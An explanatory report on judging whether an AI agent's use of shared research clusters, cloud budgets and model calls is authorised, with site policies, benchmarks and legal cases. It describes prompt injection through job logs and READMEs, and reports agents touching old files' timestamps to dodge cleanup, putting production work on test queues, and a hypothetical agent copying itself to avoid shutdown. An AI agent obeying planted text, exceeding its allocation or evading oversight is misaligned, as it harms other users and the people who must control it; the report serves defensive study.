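# How to determine whether an AI agent's use of shared computing resources is authorised

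## What has to be decided, and the terms used

Authorising an AI agent's use of shared computing means deciding whether the agent may use, for a given piece of work, computer time that belongs to someone else or that many people pay for. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It reads and edits files, runs commands, inspects the results and chooses what to run next. Research groups let agents submit work to university clusters, and companies let them start machines in a cloud account. Nearly every agent also calls a language model, and an employer or university may buy those calls in bulk.

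On some machines agents already account for much of the load. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, analysed logs from a Harvard research cluster for 7 July to 1 August 2026, when 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs. People who ran coding agents were 19.5% of the users observed but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs and 42.7% of the GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the chip that does most AI computing, in use for one hour). These shares are estimates, because agents and humans work under the same accounts. The researchers inferred which of them was acting by tracing what had started each process on the login machines, and they attributed a process to an agent if a known agent program had started it.

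### How people share computers, and how an agent gets access

A cluster is a set of computers, called nodes, that many users share through a job scheduler. According to SchedMD's *Overview*, Slurm, a common scheduler, gives users access to nodes for a period of time, starts and monitors their work there, and manages a queue when requests compete. A user connects to a login node, a shared machine for editing and preparation, and submits a job, stating the processors, memory, GPUs and time it needs. The job then waits in the queue, where its place depends on factors such as its age and the fair share of the user's research group, as Zheng and colleagues explain. The hardware is finite, so a wasted job can delay another group's useful work.

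The word "account" has two meanings here. A user account is a person's login. A Slurm account is an allocation of computing resources to which jobs are charged. GSI, a German research centre, compares it to a bank account in its cluster documentation, because it holds a credit that its users consume over a period. This report uses "project account" to mean a Slurm account. One person may draw on several project accounts.

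Cloud computing mostly removes the queue. The provider starts machines on request and bills the holder of the cloud account, so users share a budget rather than a fixed set of processors.

Model calls are a shared resource that is easy to overlook because an agent can't do anything without them. Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC*, a guide for users of a Finnish university cluster, describes a coding agent as just a script that packages the user's code, questions and data into a prompt for a remote model. The user pays for the calls through a subscription or an API key (a secret string that identifies the customer), or the university pays through its own gateway. At Harvard, researchers who follow the Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* sign in to Claude through the university. The program saves that login in the researcher's home directory, and the login works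 on every node and in batch jobs, so an agent can use the university's access at night with nobody at the keyboard.

The agent usually has no identity of its own on these systems. The researcher logs in and starts the agent from her session, or runs it on her laptop, where her keys already are. The operating system then treats the agent's commands as hers. NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, warns users that agents have "the same permissions that you do", and the *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer, contains much the same warning.

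Some designers have chosen this arrangement on purpose. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific workflows, every process, including every agent, runs under the user's ID with the user's token. Agents have no separate service account. The advantage is that an agent can never do more than its user could, and every job can be traced to a named person. The drawback is that the agent has all of the user's permissions, which is far more than any one task requires.

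### Authentication, permission and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, using a password, a cryptographic key or a token. Permission is what the access-control system then lets that account or credential do, such as read a directory, submit to a queue or charge a project. Authorisation means that those entitled to allow a particular use have allowed it, on terms they set.

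Authorisation covers more than permission because its terms can include conditions that no computer checks, such as a purpose, a limit set in an email or a ban on commercial work. An employee who buys a holiday with the company card has permission, because the card works, but not authorisation. A new student can also be authorised without having permission, if the project leader agrees that the student can use the project's computing before an administrator has added them to the system.

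The Slurm scheduler shows what permission covers. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, Slurm attaches its rules to an "association", a combination of cluster, project account, user and, optionally, partition (a named group of nodes with its own queue). If a site switches enforcement on, Slurm rejects any job whose association is missing from its database. The site can also set a quota, a technical limit on how much an account or project may consume. One such limit caps the total processor-minutes or GPU-minutes of a project account, and once the project reaches it, Slurm kills the running jobs that use that resource and starts no new ones. A gentler setting starts a job only if the remaining balance is enough for it to finish. But an association has no entry for a task or purpose, so two jobs that name the same user, project account and resources get the same result from these checks,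 whatever they compute.

Much of the technical literature uses "authorisation" to mean what this report calls permission. IEEE's *Authorization* defines it as the process of determining whether an authenticated entity has permission for a requested action. The *authorization* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen definitions from official documents. Several define the word as a right, a permission or an access privilege. Others define it as a senior official's decision to let a whole system operate. One defines it as the check that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity", which is closer to the wide sense.

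Papers on agents describe authorisation differently. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says servers should identify the agent, or the user behind it, and then determine what the agent may do. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), on the security of scientific clusters, says scheduler policy and file permissions handle authorisation. It adds that this leaves a gap, because the system verifies identity and resource ownership but doesn't continuously verify that an agent's actions stay faithful to the user's task.

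Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish permission from authorisation much as this report does. They use "permission" for a rule that allows one specific operation, and "authorisation" for giving the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. They use "approval" for an explicit confirmation by the user or a reviewer before a sensitive step. *ASCEND* (2026), which describes a personal agent for scientific computing, notes a similar distinction in security research on clusters, between valid credentials and authorised behaviour. Readers have to check which sense a paper uses, since "the agent was authorised" may mean only that the login worked.

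### Four questions about any use

If permission does not settle the matter, something else has to. Four facts about a use decide whether it is authorised:

- Where did the instruction come from? The task source is whoever or whatever the agent took it from. Usually this is the principal, but an agent also reads files, web pages and messages, and it may act on text it finds there.
- Whose resource is it? The resource owner is the party entitled to decide who may use it and on what terms. There may be several, for instance the university that runs a cluster and the professor who controls a share of it.
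- What is the resource for? Research computing usually comes as an allocation, an amount of computing that a programme or site grants to a project for a stated purpose.
- Who gains? The beneficiary of a computation may be neither the user nor the party who pays.

Institutions have applied these conditions to human users for years, and the rules of ACCESS include all four. ACCESS is the US programme that allocates time on a national set of research computers, many of which the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds in whole or in part. In December 2025 ACCESS (2025) issued version 1.4 of its acceptable use policy. Every user accepts the policy when creating an ID and again every twelve months.

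The condition on the task source is recent. Users must not let any other person use their accounts at the computing sites, "nor automated processes not initiated by you". The previous version, which ACCESS (2023) published in August of that year, banned only use by other people. The new clause does not mention AI, though the timing suggests that agents were part of the reason for it. On a plain reading, a researcher may let an agent work under her login if she started it, but not if a colleague did. The clause is less clear about a job that her own agent submits without her asking for it, because she initiated the process and the clause refers only to processes.

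The policy is firmer about purpose. Users may do only work that is consistent with the stated goals of the allocation request, the conditions of the approved project and the policies of the site that runs the machine. The goals are written in the submitted request. ACCESS requires only an abstract for the smallest allocations and a written project description for larger ones.

As for the beneficiary, ACCESS forbids the use of its resources for financial gain and reserves allocations for education, training and open research intended for publication. Eligibility depends on what happens to the results rather than on who employs the researcher. Under the programme's allocation rules, a researcher at a US company can lead a project if the company is willing to publish the work, and only proprietary or confidential work is excluded.

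Several parties share ownership. Under the policy, three parties may each regulate, suspend or end a user's access: the "access-granting organizations", the principal investigator (the researcher who leads the project) and the resource providers (the sites that run the machines). The policy doesn't define "access-granting organizations", but the phrase presumably covers ACCESS itself and NSF, the main funder, which approves the allocation rules. The parties also have different powers. The principal investigator adds people to the project, while a site can approve, modify or decline a request to turn the project's credits into time on its own machine. ACCESS does not let anyone, including the principal investigator, move credits or computing units from one project to another, even if the same person leads both.

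UC Davis' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) similarly restricts the university's cluster to uses that the principal investigator has approved and that comply with university policy. NERSC limits use to the approved project scope and explicitly applies this limit to coding agents.

All these conditions depend on the user's agreement to follow them. The lead investigator must ensure that project members keep the rules, and a user who breaks them can lose access to the whole programme. This is reasonable for human users, since a researcher generally knows which project she is working on when she submits a job. Her agent has not agreed to the rules, and it has no record of the project's goals unless someone provides them. Her agreement can cover the agent's work only to the extent that she asked for that work.

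### The running example

The invented case below illustrates these distinctions. It is adapted from *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026), a position paper on how text in an agent's working material can divert it from its task. In Li's case, a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in project A. The numbers and rules below are additions to Li's case.

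A researcher works on a university cluster that runs Slurm. She is a member of project A, which has an allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours, and of project B, which has 4,000. The projects have different leaders and stated goals. The university's policy matches that of ACCESS on the four points, and computing units stay within their project. One of her jobs in A has failed. She starts an agent from her own login, asks it to find out why, and tells it to rerun the job using at most 40 GPU-hours, enough to run four GPUs for ten hours.

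If neither project has used any GPU time yet and the only quotas are the two project totals, her permission extends to 14,000 GPU-hours, 350 times what the task allows. In Slurm's units, the quota on A is 600,000 GPU-minutes and her own limit for the task is 2,400. She gave the agent that limit in a conversation, and the scheduler has no record of it.

The table takes six things the agent might do. Authentication succeeds in every one, because the credentials are really hers.

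| What the agent does | Does the system permit it? | Is it authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the failed job once, charged to A, for 38 GPU-hours | Yes | Yes |
| Reruns it five times, charged to A, for 190 GPU-hours in all | Yes | No: she set a limit of 40 |
| Reruns it once, charged to B | Yes | No: B's allocation is for other work, and she asked for a run in A |
| Submits a different job in A because a line in the log calls for it | Yes | No: the instruction did not come from her |
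| At her request, runs a simulation for a friend's company, charged to A | Yes | No: the work is outside A's goals and the company gains |
| Reruns the failed job, charged to a project C that she does not belong to | No, if the site enforces associations | No |

The friend's company is included because it is the only unauthorised case in which the agent does exactly what its principal asked. The principal cannot authorise this use because the university and the leader of A never gave her the authority to do so.

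An agent can charge the wrong project through a simple omission, even if it is not confused and has not read a malicious log. Slurm charges each job to the user's default project account unless the submission names another, as DTU's *Slurm accounting* describes for a Danish university's cluster. Suppose the researcher's default is B. If the agent writes a new job script to replace the broken one and omits the line naming A, Slurm charges the rerun to B without an error message. The Slurm manual page hosted by LLNL, a US national laboratory, includes a command for changing the project account after submission, so she can correct the mistake if she notices it in time.

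## Who set the task

Finding out who set a task means tracing the agent's action back to an instruction, then checking whether the source of that instruction was entitled to give it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, divide the tracing into two questions: which inputs caused the action, and where those inputs came from. Both can be hard to answer because, by the time an agent submits a job, it has usually read the user's request, several files, the output of its own commands and perhaps notes from earlier sessions, any of which may have influenced the job.

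### Where an instruction can come from

The task usually comes from the principal. The researcher in the running example asked for a diagnosis and a rerun, so an agent that reruns the job in project A is following an instruction she was entitled to give. Her entitlement has limits, so the simulation for her friend's company is unauthorised even though it also traces back to her.

Someone other than the researcher may also instruct her agent. The leader of project A can tell it to stop using the project's hours, because the leader has some control over them. A labmate who asks it to run his own job has no such authority, and under the ACCESS policy he would arguably be using the researcher's account. The agent also has to confirm that a message really came from the leader, since anyone can sign an email with the leader's name. If another agent sent the message, the researcher's agent has to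 trace the request back to the person who started it.

Agents also take instructions from text they read while working, such as a web page or a job log. Whoever wrote the text usually has no authority over the agent, and the agent often can't tell who that was. In a prompt injection, the agent takes its task from text that its principal only wanted it to read. On clusters, much of this text arrives with software. Zheng and colleagues found that 58.1% of the people who ran agents at Harvard used them to copy or install code from a code host or package registry, while 15.6% used them to search the web. They conclude that a realistic attack would sit in a README file, a setup script or the documentation inside a program.

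Finally, an agent can form a goal of its own. The trace then ends at the agent, which has no authority to set its own objectives. In their formal paper, Siu and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that copies itself to another server to avoid shutdown. Zheng and colleagues observed more mundane cases at Harvard, where agents put production work on test queues and updated the timestamps of old files so that the cluster's cleanup would not delete them. Presumably nobody asked the agents to do this, and they did it to finish their work.

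Every agent has to choose some of its own means, so the difficulty is telling a choice of means from a new goal. *Position*, a companion paper (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), calls the first refinement and the second drift. An agent fixing a login bug refines its task if it also updates a related security library, but drifts if it starts to optimise unrelated database queries.

### The confused deputy

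Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. The billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system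 opened the file, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

The operating system's check worked as intended, correctly establishing that the compiler could write in SYSX. But a user who had no right to write there had chosen the file, and the check did not cover whose behalf the compiler was acting on. Checking only the user's permission would have failed in a different way, because the user had no right to write the statistics that the company wanted the compiler to save. As Hardy explains, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the company, but it could not specify which one to use for a given write.

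Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the programmers had written the output code before that name existed, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the staff added the licence that let the compiler write to SYSX. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two.

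Hardy prefers a different design based on capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for her output file. A user with no right to the billing file can't supply a capability for it, so the compiler can't overwrite that file by mistake.

The compiler could do more than its user could, whereas an agent with a researcher's login usually has exactly the researcher's permissions. The party who lacks authority is then whoever wrote the text the agent reads. The formal paper by Siu and colleagues reserves "confused deputy" for cases like the compiler's, such as an employee who can't open the salary records but gets them through an agent that can. *Position*, also by Siu and colleagues, applies the term to prompt injection as well. The wider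 usage fits Hardy's diagnosis, since in both cases a program uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks it.

The agent's case is also harder to fix. Tymshare's programmers knew which part of the compiler wrote statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could attach the right authority to each. A language model receives its instructions and the data it reads in the same input. NIST describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an old problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A capability would still help, because an agent whose only credential is for project A can't charge work to project B, no matter what it reads. But the agent could still follow an instruction it found in a log and run a different job in project A.

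### Four properties of an authorised action

In *Position*, Siu and colleagues argue that research on agent security has mostly looked at the wrong thing, namely whether an instruction or an action looks harmful. They propose four properties, all of which must hold at every step:

- **Source authorisation:** the command came from a source that the agent's deployer has authorised to give commands. An agent that is summarising a web page violates this if it obeys a sentence on the page that claims an administrator's authority.
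- **Task alignment:** an authorised source has approved the agent's overall objective. A support agent that is investigating one user's failed login violates this if it starts to change the password rules for other people in the organisation.
- **Action alignment:** each action serves the current objective. An agent with instructions to free disk space may delete a production database. It is still trying to free space, but the request did not authorise that.
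- **Data isolation:** information stays within the boundaries between users, sessions and levels of privilege. A legal research agent violates this if it tells one attorney the sealed name of a witness that it learned while working for another.

One failure often leads to the next. In an example from the same paper, a help-desk agent is investigating why a user named Bob can't log in, and a forged entry in the support logs describes Bob as an administrator. The agent believes the entry, changes its plan, gives Bob administrator rights and saves the false fact for later sessions. Its actions are consistent with the wrong objective it has accepted, so checking each one against the current goal doesn't reveal a problem.

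To support the claim that content can't settle the matter, one author checked all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo (27) and WASP (18), two benchmarks that test whether agents obey planted instructions. For each task, the author looked for an ordinary situation in which a user might ask for the same thing, and found one every time. Deleting a file could be routine cleanup, and adding an outsider as owner of a code project could be part of bringing in a new technical lead.

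This was one person's judgement, and the paper reports no second reader or test for plausibility. Some of the pairings are strained. The author explains an instruction to move $30,000 in amounts under $10,000 as a way to stay within daily transfer limits, although a bank might well suspect the customer of avoiding its reporting rules. The perfect score is also less surprising than it looks, because the attacks mostly use functions that agents have for legitimate work. A few weak entries don't invalidate the argument, since one plausible innocent reading is enough to show that the wording of a task doesn't make it an attack. But the exercise doesn't measure how often each request is innocent in practice, and an unusual request is still some evidence that something is wrong.

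Source authorisation is also hard to define because agents have to let some outside text guide them. If a user says to follow a recipe, the agent should use the oven temperature in the recipe, though the recipe's author has no authority over it. In their formal paper, Siu and colleagues therefore make an exception for an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the task.

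The exception is too broad. In the paper's notation, H<sub>a</sub> is 1 if an action serves the user's objective and 0 if it doesn't. Action alignment requires that H<sub>a</sub> = 1. Source authorisation requires that the source be authenticated *or* that H<sub>a</sub> = 1. Any action that meets the first requirement therefore meets the second, so the source never affects the result. The source should matter in one of the paper's own examples, though. A user asks a cooking agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment method. Paying serves the task, but Siu and colleagues class this as a violation because only the user may choose how to pay.

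The payment example is a better guide for shared computing than the formula, because choosing a project account means choosing who pays. It suggests tracing each part of an action separately. An agent may take the oven temperature from a recipe but not the payment method. Similarly, it may use a log to learn that a job ran out of memory, but not to decide which project to charge. *Position* states the rule without the exception. Read literally, that rule would stop a debugging agent from using a fix suggested in an error message.

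### The hijacked agent on a research cluster

Li describes the same failure on research clusters and calls it the "hijacked authorized agent". Something the agent reads during ordinary work leads it outside its assigned task, although the user's account and the agent's tools permit every individual action. The attacker in Li's model has no administrator access, steals no password and doesn't alter the language model. The attacker only needs to influence something the agent will read, such as a result file, job output, a tool description, a shared directory or a message from another agent.

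A site can't tell agents to ignore job logs, because the logs contain the evidence an agent needs to repair the job. Shared storage also prolongs the problem, since text that someone leaves in a scratch directory may stay there until another person's agent reads it.

The following table is adapted from Li's comparison of existing controls with the information needed to recognise a hijacked agent.

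| Existing control | What it verifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login and identity checks | Who the user is | Whether the action began with the user's request or with planted text |
| File permissions and network zones | What the account may reach | Whether the current task needs it |
| Scheduler accounting and quotas | How much the account has used | Whether the user asked for that use |
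| Separation between users | That users can't interfere with one another | Redirection inside one user's own session |
| Monitoring of files and network traffic | Data movement over the channels it watches | Disclosure through an approved channel, such as a normal model call |
| Logs of the agent's actions | What the agent did | Whether the task or planted text led it to do so |

Most of the gaps exist because none of these controls records what the user asked for. An investigator can't reconstruct the request from accounting logs and permission lists alone, unless the agent's own software saved it and linked it to the actions that followed.

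Li's position paper contains no measurements, and the comparison in the table rests on reasoning about the controls. Li plans to take measurements with a benchmark called TaskBound. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an explicit policy and a fixed procedure for deciding whether the agent broke it. The benchmark would measure whether agents finish the work, whether planted content diverts them, and whether a defence helps without making the workflow unusable. As of early October 2026, Li does not appear to have published any TaskBound results. *AOBench*, an existing benchmark for agents on research clusters, fails any agent that violates the permissions of the requester's role, but a hijacked agent in Li's sense stays within those permissions.

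The closest measurements come from cloud computing. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, planted instructions in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight language models acting as debugging agents. When the prompt left the agents free to act, the rate at which they ran the planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. The risk therefore depends heavily on the model, and companies have since released newer ones. The study also supports the argument against judging by content alone. Scanners from three large cloud providers mostly missed the planted instructions inside logs but caught the same instructions in isolation.

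### A line in the job log

Suppose the log of the researcher's failed job contains an instruction to resubmit under project B. The agent reads the log, finds that the job ran out of memory, raises the memory request and resubmits the job, charged to B. The rerun uses four GPUs for 9.5 hours, or 38 GPU-hours, which is within her limit of 40. Slurm records her name, project B and the 38 GPU-hours.

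If the agent's software had also recorded the source of each part of the submission, the record might look like this:

| Part of the submission | Where it came from | Was it within that source's authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the job | The researcher's request | Yes |
| Use four GPUs for 9.5 hours | Her original job script | Yes, and it is within her limit |
| Request more memory | The agent's decision, based on an error message in the log | Yes: she asked it to find the fault and rerun the job |
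| Charge project B | Another line in the log | No: the author of that line can't choose who pays |

The useful error message and the instruction about project B come from the same file, so labelling the whole log "trusted" or "untrusted" would be wrong for one of them. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) makes a similar distinction in an example where an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel traces back to company policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number traces back to the customer's request. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the tool an agent used, the values it supplied, the result and the later steps that relied on the result. It also separates whether those values came from an authorised source from whether the call worked.

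Such a record would distinguish cases that look identical in Slurm. The charge to B is unauthorised in every case, but the right response depends on the cause. If the researcher told the agent to charge B, she needs a reminder of the rules. If the agent left out the account line and Slurm used her default, she should correct the script. If the instruction came from the log, the site should find out who wrote it and whether other people's agents have read it. The author may have meant no harm; a labmate's script, for example, might print that advice for everyone because his own jobs belong to B.

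This record is much harder to produce than to read. An agent's software can note where each piece of text came from when it arrives, but it can't easily tell which piece changed the model's decision. Siu and colleagues call this an open problem, because current methods give only coarse approximations and influence is a matter of degree. A model's own account of which instruction it followed may be made up afterwards. In this example, though, if project B appears only in that one line of the agent's inputs, the line is very probably the source. An investigator could also repeat the run several times without the line and see whether the agent still chooses B.

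A further problem on a cluster is that agents work directly through the command line and the scheduler, which Zheng and colleagues point out leaves no natural place to record where a decision came from. They suggest marking outside text as tainted, tracking its influence on later decisions, and requiring an untainted source of authority for any privileged action. If a site treated a change of project account as privileged, the agent would have to ask the researcher before charging B.

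Marking outside text probably isn't enough if the model can still follow instructions in it. In AgentDojo results that Siu and colleagues cite, marking outside text or repeating the user's request reduced successful attacks by at most 28%, while filtering the tools the agent could use reduced them by 88%.

### When the task is exploratory

All of this assumes that someone can say what the task was. The researcher's request was fairly narrow but still ambiguous. She set a limit of 40 GPU-hours for the rerun but didn't mention test jobs. Suppose the agent runs six tests of 4 GPU-hours each to find the fault, then runs the full job for 38, using 62 GPU-hours in total. The safer reading is that her limit covered the whole task, so the agent exceeded it by 22, but she stated the limit only for the rerun. Tracing the jobs to their source doesn't resolve this, since all seven lead back to her request.

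Authorisation is harder to determine when the request is broad. A researcher may ask an agent to find out why a set of simulations gives unstable results, and each test depends on what the last one showed. Zheng and colleagues found that users or their agents cancelled 10.3% of agent-submitted jobs, compared with 2.3% of human-submitted jobs, and that a resubmission followed most cancellations. A researcher who works this way has not approved each job individually. Whether a job falls under her instruction depends on whether it serves her goal, and judging that may take someone who knows the science.

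Even clear overreach can be hard to classify. The formal paper by Siu and colleagues classifies a cooking agent that adds a recommended pan to a grocery order as having drifted from its task. *Position*, also by Siu and colleagues, treats a grocery agent's order of a blender as a single bad action within an intact task. Neither agent had authority to buy the item, so the label hardly matters. It matters more in exploratory work, where describing the objective slightly more broadly can turn an unauthorised job into an authorised one.

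Li lists as open questions how users should specify the scope of exploratory work and how much security results depend on that specification. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests what happens when the scope is already known. The researchers wrote the scope of each AgentDojo task from a clean version of the task. Limiting agents to that scope, rather than giving them broad authority, reduced the rate at which the benchmark flagged an attack by 58.3 percentage points in one comparison (95% interval 25.0 to 91.7) and 33.3 in another (8.3 to 66.7). These intervals are wide, and the researchers chose the tasks by hand. The results suggest that a task boundary helps when someone can write it down in advance, which a researcher often can't do for exploratory work. A boundary also doesn't catch every mistake made within it. In an earlier pilot for the same study, an agent made a legitimate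 payment twice.

A researcher can still decide in advance whatever doesn't depend on what the agent discovers, such as which project's allocation to use and how many GPU-hours the tests and the rerun may take in total. She might allow 24 GPU-hours for tests and 40 for the rerun, all from project A, and tell the agent to ask before exceeding either figure. The agent could then choose its own tests, but it would need a new instruction from her before using any of project B's allocation.

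## Who owns the resource and whose consent is needed

A new instruction from the researcher would not be enough to let her agent use project B's hours, because she is only one of several people and organisations with a say over them. The second step in judging a use is to list everyone with a say over the resource and check that each has consented.

Few of these parties hear about individual jobs. They give most of their consent in advance, through a policy, the terms of a grant or a user agreement, so checking for consent mostly means reading these documents. The two things to check are whether the terms cover an agent as well as the person who runs it, and whether they are still in force.

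### The layers of ownership

The machines usually belong to a university, a government laboratory or a cloud company. The owner decides whether outsiders may use them and what kinds of work are prohibited. It often leaves daily decisions to an operating site, whose staff set queue limits, write the acceptable use policy and stop jobs that cause trouble. The same university may be both the owner and the operating site. On some clusters, a research group buys its own nodes and the university runs them. The group can decide who has priority on those nodes, but it still has to follow the site's rules on agents.

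A funder that paid for the machines, or for time on them, attaches conditions to the money. The researcher gets the funder's consent indirectly. For instance, a user who accepts the ACCESS rules deals with ACCESS and the site rather than with the NSF.

The holder of the allocation, normally the principal investigator, decides who may use the project's computing hours and for which parts of its work. The holder can't waive the terms attached to those hours.

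The account user decides whether an agent may run under her login and how much it may consume. She has the least authority to grant, however, because everything she can do on the cluster depends on someone else's consent. People can easily mistake her for the owner because the system checks only her credentials.

Providers outside the cluster also have a say, including the company that runs the agent's language model and any website that the agent downloads code from or logs in to. The researcher or her university accepted each provider's terms, which may restrict automated use. If the university buys the model calls, it also decides which of its staff may make them and for what purpose.

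One task can therefore need several lists. To diagnose the failed job, the researcher's agent uses GPU-hours from project A and model calls from the university's contract. The leader of project A can consent to the use of the GPU-hours but not the model calls.

Each party can consent only to its own part, so a single refusal makes the use unauthorised. A site's ban on agents applies even if the leader of B welcomes them, and a site that allows agents doesn't oblige any project leader to let them use the project's hours.

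Terms that don't mention agents are harder to interpret, since many were written before agents were in use. A researcher can reasonably assume that permission to run scripts covers a coding assistant whose commands she reads first. She has weaker grounds for assuming it covers an agent that works overnight and chooses its own jobs, because the site may never have considered that. She can email the help desk before running such an agent, which is easier than resolving a dispute later.

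### How three sites treat agents

Some sites now have written rules for agents, and the rules differ a good deal. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* is the strictest of the three considered here. It bans workflows in which an AI system can act repeatedly, without a person approving each action, until it reaches a goal or threshold that the user set. Its examples include resubmitting jobs based on earlier results, changing resource requests and resubmitting, and directing sub-agents. The university's shorter page, *Agentic AI*, adds that an agent may not submit a job or run a system command unless the user has explicitly approved the action. Researchers may still train models, run chatbots on compute nodes and use assistants that suggest code.

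The ban covers the running example, because an agent that reads the log, raises the memory request and resubmits the job is changing a resource request based on an earlier result. Arizona permits this with restrictions if the researcher reviews and approves the submission. If she has gone home and the agent resubmits without her approval, it is a violation even if the agent stays under her limit of 40 GPU-hours. She set that limit only in the conversation, and Arizona does not count safeguards that exist only in prompts or agent instructions as human oversight.

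The University of Arizona's reasons are that agents may behave unpredictably or get around safeguards, and that staff may be unable to reconstruct afterwards what an agent did. On a shared machine, the damage also affects people who never chose to run an agent. The AgentDojo results in the previous section support the rule about prompts, since reminders and markings in the text stopped far fewer attacks than restrictions on the agent's tools. Those results concern attacks rather than honest mistakes, but in both cases nothing enforces a limit in a prompt if the model doesn't follow it.

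The main drawback is that agents become much less useful. In the exploratory case from the previous section, with six tests and a full run, the researcher would have to approve at least seven submissions as well as the commands in between. Work would stop whenever she was asleep or in a meeting. A person who approves dozens of commands an hour may also stop reading them, which would make the approvals useless as a safeguard.

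The ban is also hard to enforce because the agent works under the user's login, so staff have to infer from behaviour that an agent is acting. The policy lets them stop work that looks like an unsupervised agent before they know what the user intended. They may therefore sometimes kill an ordinary script, such as those researchers have long used to resubmit failed jobs. Arizona's case for treating agents differently from scripts depends on agents being less predictable.

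Purdue University's research computing centre, RCAC, has observed that researchers already use agents to write job scripts and debug failures. *Agentic AI at RCAC* describes the centre's approach as "proactive engagement, not prohibition". Staff publish files that describe each cluster to an agent, so that it is less likely to write a script for a scheduler the site doesn't run or try to load software that doesn't exist. They also publish settings that block the most dangerous commands. The centre calls all of this a prototype.

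In return, Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* holds users accountable for everything the agent does, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". Any substantial computation must go through Slurm, and users should tell their agents to state a time limit and the correct project account for every job. Naming the account would prevent an accidental charge to the researcher's default project. Users should also set up the agent to ask before deleting files or doing anything else that is hard to undo.

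Purdue's approach keeps agents useful, but its time limit protects less than it seems to because it applies to each job and doesn't cap the number of jobs. A four-GPU job with a ten-hour limit can use 40 GPU-hours, so five such jobs can use 200 without breaking the limit. Holding a user accountable also comes too late for other groups, since suspending her doesn't give them back their place in the queue. Purdue RCAC warns that an agent can issue commands faster than a person can read them, so a user may have to answer for something she had no real chance to stop.

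CHTC, the Center for High Throughput Computing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is mostly concerned about the Access Point, a shared computer where users prepare work and hand it to a scheduler named HTCondor, which runs it elsewhere. CHTC advises users to use agents to prepare and troubleshoot jobs, but not to run the scientific workload directly. An agent on the Access Point can fill the disk with temporary files, query the queue in a tight loop or start background services that keep running after the user has left, any of which slows everyone down.

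The advice is mainly about where the computation happens. CHTC does not forbid agents from submitting HTCondor jobs, but it tells users to review commands first and not to leave agents unattended for long. It also suggests putting an instruction file in the project directory, with rules such as asking before any command that changes many files, but says this does not replace reviewing what the agent does. The site can adopt this approach with very little effort, but it depends on users reading the guidance and staying nearby. An agent that does not follow its instruction file can overload the Access Point before anybody notices.

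The table applies the three sets of rules to the failed job.

| | Arizona | Purdue | CHTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submits the rerun while the researcher is away | Banned | No ban, but the job must go through the scheduler with a time limit | No outright ban, but CHTC advises against long unattended runs |
| The agent submits it after she has reviewed and approved the command | Permitted with restrictions | Permitted | Permitted |
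| She writes a limit into the agent's instructions | Does not count as oversight | Expected, along with settings that make the agent ask before risky actions | Recommended, but she must still review |
| Who answers for the result | The researcher | The researcher | The researcher |

The sites agree only on the last row. When the researcher is responsible for her agent's actions, the site knows whom to contact if something goes wrong, but she gains no new permissions. If she had no right to charge a job to B, her agent had none either.

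### Why a user's consent may not bind the owner

US courts have considered two disputes about websites in which a company's product accessed someone else's computers with the consent of people who had accounts there, and the computers' owner objected. Neither dispute concerned an allocation of compute, so they apply to a cluster only by analogy.

The older case is *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Power Ventures, a smaller social network, accessed the data of Facebook users and triggered messages promoting its own site. Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop and blocked its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but Power continued.

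Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. As Mondaq's *The Law and Business of Social Media* (2016) recounts, the court found that Power could reasonably have thought consent from Facebook's users was enough until the letter, but was breaking the law after it. The law firm Severson's note on the case summarises the rule as requiring consent from both Facebook and its users. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an owner may revoke access even if users have voluntarily handed over their credentials.

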